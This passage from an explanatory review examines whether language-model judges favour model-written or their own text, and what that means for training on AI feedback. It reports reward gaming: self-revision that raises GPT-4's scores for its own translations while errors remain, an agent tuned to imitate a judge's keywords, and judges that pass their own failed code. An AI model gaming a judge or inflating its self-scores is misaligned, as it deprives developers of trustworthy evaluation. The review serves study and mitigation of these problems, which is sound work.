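These results weaken the idea that GPT-4 favours its own summaries, and therefore the idea that GPT-3.5's summaries scored well in G-Eval because they resembled GPT-4's. They don't show whether GPT-4 favours model-written text in general, because both the judge's answer and its replacement came from models, and the subtraction removes any credit GPT-4 gives to all such text.

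### A shared taste for model-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested that general preference in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which *PNAS* published in 2025. They asked whether language models choosing on people's behalf would favour goods and work described by other language models. Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt their results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* from the public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices.

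The experiment used 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. A person had described each item, and five models each wrote their own description. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. The result is a grid of five writers and five judges, which G-Eval lacked.

The judges chose product descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between 26 and 59 percentage points more often than people did. They picked GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Since people mostly preferred the human-written descriptions, better writing is a poor explanation for the gap, unless those people were bad judges of product descriptions.

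Żatuchin then asked how much of the preference was for a judge's own model. As in the invented grid above, this is the average rate at which judges chose their own model's text, minus the average rate at which they chose other models' text. For products, these rates were 0.788 and 0.775, a premium of 0.013. Over all three kinds of item, the premium was 0.019, or about two percentage points.

Żatuchin tested whether chance could explain the judges' apparent preference for their own text by reassigning which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. The preference was at least as large as the observed one in 17 of them (p = 0.14). A writer's own model was its most favourable judge in only 4 of 15 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance.

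The same-vendor figure is the most relevant to G-Eval because it covers GPT-4 judging GPT-3.5's text and GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's. It was −0.022 (p = 0.72), so these judges chose each other's text slightly less often than expected from the rest of the grid. But the figure rests on one pair of models, with two figures in each of the three grids, and Żatuchin concedes that the test has almost no power, so it could easily have missed a real same-family preference.

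The own-model result is more certain. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05, but could have missed one below about 0.04. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business.

Of these experiments, this one best supports reading G-Eval's result as a preference for model-written text. But it involved choosing between two descriptions, mostly of products and films, rather than rating news summaries. The preference also isn't universal, since the judges in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* favoured human summaries by wide margins.

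Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Żatuchin cites work by Awuni and colleagues, who found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own output. Philipp and colleagues, using medical questions, found increases of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Google's Gemma models. These effects are much smaller than the 26 to 59 points for products, though the studies measured different things. G-Eval's gap was at most a quarter of a point on its rating scale, so even a modest family effect could account for a good part of it.

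## Does the finding count against training models on AI feedback?

Developers can use a judge's scores to train a model as well as to evaluate one. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores or ranks them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. In the standard version, developers first train a separate reward model on the judge's choices, and the reward model then scores the answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also tried using the judge's score directly as the reward, which worked better.

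AI feedback is appealing largely because it is cheaper than human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, and one from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent. It also gives a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent but biased. Noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons but a consistent bias doesn't, so even a small bias in a judge's scores could matter in training.

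### The warning and its later use

Liu and colleagues warned that using a judge's scores as the reward for further training may lead language models to reinforce themselves and fit "their own evaluation criteria" instead of the task's true criteria. A summariser trained this way might learn to write whatever GPT-4 scores highly, without its summaries becoming more useful to readers.

The conference version of the paper repeats the warning under its limitations. The ethics statement is worded more loosely and mentions developers who overestimate their systems or unintentionally reinforce biases in them. The paper's conclusion calls the analysis preliminary, but neither of these passages does. Liu and colleagues did not train any models, so their warning is a prediction.

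The warning also goes beyond G-Eval's experiment, because it concerns training a model on its own criteria, and GPT-4 scored summaries by a different model, GPT-3.5.

Three later papers that discuss self-favouring judges don't rely on the result. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied models that revise their text using their own scores. They cite G-Eval only as a method for scoring text with GPT-4, and credit Liu, Moosavi and Lin for the finding that evaluators favour text from their own underlying model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn of a similar feedback loop, but cite Xu and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues for it. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, checked their judges for own-family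 bias and cite a different paper. None of the three uses the experiment, so none turns its finding that GPT-4 favoured GPT-3.5's text into a claim that models favour themselves, though the original warning comes closest to doing so.

### When does a tilt change what a model learns?

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) separates the true signal in a reward, R\*, from a bias, δ. For a text x, this can be written as

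score(x) = R\*(x) + δ(x)

The training algorithm receives only the total, so it will increase δ if that is the easier way to get a high score. But it can do so only if δ differs between the texts it compares. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to everything a model writes and nothing to what people write.

| Text | True worth | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate from the model in training | 3.95 | 4.05 |
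| Second candidate from the same model | 3.85 | 3.95 |
| Writer's text | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The first candidate beats the second by 0.10 with or without the tilt, so the model learns the same thing from the comparison. With the tilt, the writer's text loses to the first candidate even though it is the best of the three.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the cancellation exact. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and converts each score into an advantage:

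advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Adding 0.1 to every score raises the mean by 0.1 and doesn't change the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. A reward model trained on pairs is also unaffected, because its training depends only on the difference between the two scores.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) argued that a judge's preference for its own answers is a problem for ranking different models, but much less of one for RLAIF, where the compared answers come from one model.

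A uniform tilt matters when human and model texts compete, as in preference pairs that include both, or when a developer uses a judge to filter training data. For example, a pool might hold equal numbers of human and model texts, with the quality of each kind normally distributed around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the developer keeps the top-scoring tenth, the 0.1 tilt would make about 71% of the kept texts model-written, instead of half. G-Eval's finding that GPT-3.5 had the higher average in all three groups is most relevant here, provided the lead came from bias rather than quality.

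The finding counts against training a model on its own outputs only if the judge also rewards some feature that varies among those outputs. Copying from the source text could be such a feature. Suppose a paraphrased summary deserves 3.95 and a copied one deserves 3.90. If the judge adds 0.1 for copying, the copied summary scores 4.00 and wins, so training would push the model towards copying. G-Eval's data can't test this, because Liu and colleagues reported only average scores for human writers and for GPT-3.5, and nearly all of GPT-3.5's summaries were extractive.

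### Do judges reward features that vary?

GPT-4's preference for longer answers is the clearest case. Saito and colleagues had one small model, Vicuna 7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, then asked GPT-4 to choose the better answer in pairs of them. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The longer answers might have been better, so they also compared GPT-4's choices with people's on an existing set of human preferences. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had preferred the longer answer, and much less often with those who had preferred the shorter one. The bias therefore affects comparisons between answers from a single model, which are the comparisons training requires.

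Training on AI feedback might also reinforce a preference for predictable text, since there is evidence that judges favour text they can easily predict. Wataoka and colleagues saw a risk that GPT-4 as a judge would reinforce its own style. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar risk by training small models on a judge's hidden preference.

The researchers told the judge, for example, that it loved elephants. The student model then wrote lists of invented syllables or plain numbers, and the reward for each list was based on the probability the judge assigned to it. The student received no text from the judge and was not allowed to write the animals' names. It learned only from how its own lists ranked in groups of eight. For each run, the researchers trained a second student from the same starting point with a judge that preferred another animal, so effects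 common to both judges cancelled out.

After 80 training steps, the student's preference had moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 usable versions of the experiment, at a 5% false-discovery rate. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' rewards. The effect was small: a typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the successful versions the student named almost the same animals as before when asked. Kim and Choi also used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and found that these preferences could also show up in the student's answers.

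This supports the premise that a quirk in a judge's rankings can pass to a model that trains only on its own text. But the researchers planted the quirk, and their student models had fewer than two billion parameters. Nobody has shown that GPT-4's bias towards GPT-3.5's summaries would pass to another model in this way.

### Leniency towards one's own mistakes

Pombal and colleagues found a different problem in rubric scoring, where a judge gives a yes or no verdict on each of a list of criteria. Developers increasingly use such verdicts as rewards. The team had 12 models answer questions and judge one another, and looked at criteria that an answer had failed. Their measure is

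ratio = (rate at which a judge passes its own failures) / (average rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a coding benchmark, where test programs determine what counts as a failure, GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78, and the largest Qwen model's was 0.83. GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of four bands of difficulty, which suggests that hard-to-spot mistakes don't fully explain its result. On a benchmark of following instructions, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. On medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher, out of 100, than a majority vote of five other models did.

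A judge's leniency toward its own faulty answers doesn't cancel out as a uniform bonus for all its own answers would, because correct answers already pass and can't score any higher. Suppose correct programs always pass, and a judge wrongly passes 2% of other models' faulty programs but 40% of its own. When the model judges itself, the advantage in pass rate of a correct program over a faulty one falls from 98 to 60 percentage points. The judge still rewards correct programs more on average, but its reward is a much weaker guide to correctness.

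Some developers train a model on the scores it gives its own answers, as in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025). Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make such training plateau and degenerate sooner, but they did not train any models to test this.

### What happens when a model optimises against a judge?

Xu and colleagues tested a loop similar to the one in G-Eval's warning, but without changing any model's weights. A model translated a sentence, scored the translation, revised it, and kept the revision only if it scored the revision higher. One Yoruba sentence said that some mice had been diabetic and no longer were, but GPT-4's translation said that healthy rats had developed diabetes. After two revisions, the error remained and the human score was still −11, on a scale where 0 is perfect, while GPT-4's own score had risen from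 −11 to 0.

Over ten rounds, GPT-4's average overestimate of its Yoruba translations grew from 8.06 points to 14.6, while the only human rater, a graduate student who rated 50 examples from each end of the process, found no measurable improvement. The rule for keeping revisions would also inflate any noisy judge's scores, because it selects revisions that the judge happened to score too high. The growing overestimate is therefore good evidence that optimising against a model's own scores can fail, but weaker evidence that the cause is a bias towards its own output.

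*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar drift in a system that repeatedly modified an AI agent to raise a judge's score. The judge was sensitive to certain keywords, and the system raised the score by making the agent imitate that wording, which was easier than making it more precise. The researchers tightened the instructions for a judge of code quality, but this did not fix it.

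Other results are more encouraging. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, people compared models trained on AI feedback with models trained on human feedback on three text-generation tasks, and preferred each at similar rates. AI feedback still improved the model when the judge was the same model that training had started from. This is the closest available test of self-reinforcement with people as the final judges, but it doesn't rule out a gradual drift over many rounds of training, or in qualities that the raters didn't notice.

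Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a Qwen model to talk with simulated dementia patients, partly on scores from a much larger Qwen judge. They used Claude for the main evaluation to rule out the effect of a style shared by Qwen models, and their method outperformed the alternatives. But the other trained models had also learned from the Qwen judge, so comparing them reveals little about its influence. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tested the influence of the judge's family more directly, though it improved an agent's prompts rather than its weights. On 12 new tasks, the agent's score rose by 0.069 with a judge from the original family and by 0.129 with Claude, so the improvement was not specific to one family's judge.

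The story-feedback study by Stahl and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with rewards from small scoring models that the team had fitted to human ratings. Its three judges only ranked the finished outputs, so the study doesn't test training against judges. To measure how far each judge favoured its own family, the team took the win rate the judge gave that family's smaller model and subtracted the average win rate the other two judges gave it.

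| Judge | Own-family deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | +3.80 |
| Llama 70B | +2.63 |
| Qwen 72B | −2.78 |

These deviations are small and differ in direction. They also can't reveal a preference that all three judges share, because the subtraction would cancel it out.

Five human raters did find the models better after the training. Their average score for how constructive the feedback was rose from 3.55 to 3.69 out of 5 for one Gemma model, and to 4.01 for a version that the team rewarded only for actionable suggestions. But when the first model was scored on whether its feedback identified the story's main problem, its average from the scoring model rose from about 0.67 to 0.87 out of 1, while its average human rating rose only from 4.23 to 4.24. Training can evidently raise a model's automated scores more than it improves the model's feedback in people's judgment,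 even when the scoring model has learned from human ratings.

### How developers can limit the problem

The simplest safeguard is to use a judge from another company. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, drops any judge that shares a vendor with the model it is scoring, so a judge's preference for its own model family cannot affect the result. Kim and Choi's experiments offer some support for doing the same in training. Judges built on a different model family from the student still ranked its lists by their hidden preference, but they favoured different lists, and the researchers detected no transfer to the student.

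Panels of judges also help. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including good judges mattered more than including diverse ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly concludes that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't remove it.

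Neither measure would do much about a preference for model-written text that all the judges share. That explains G-Eval's result at least as plausibly as a preference for text from the judge's own model family, and only people, or a check that doesn't depend on anyone's taste, can expose it. The textbook on human feedback reports later work in which the best balance was to send a set of challenging comparisons to people and most of the data to a model, and says AI feedback has not completely replaced human data. A developer filtering a mixed pool could also rank the human and model texts separately. A constant bias toward model text would then not affect either ranking, but the developer would still have to decide how much of each kind to keep.
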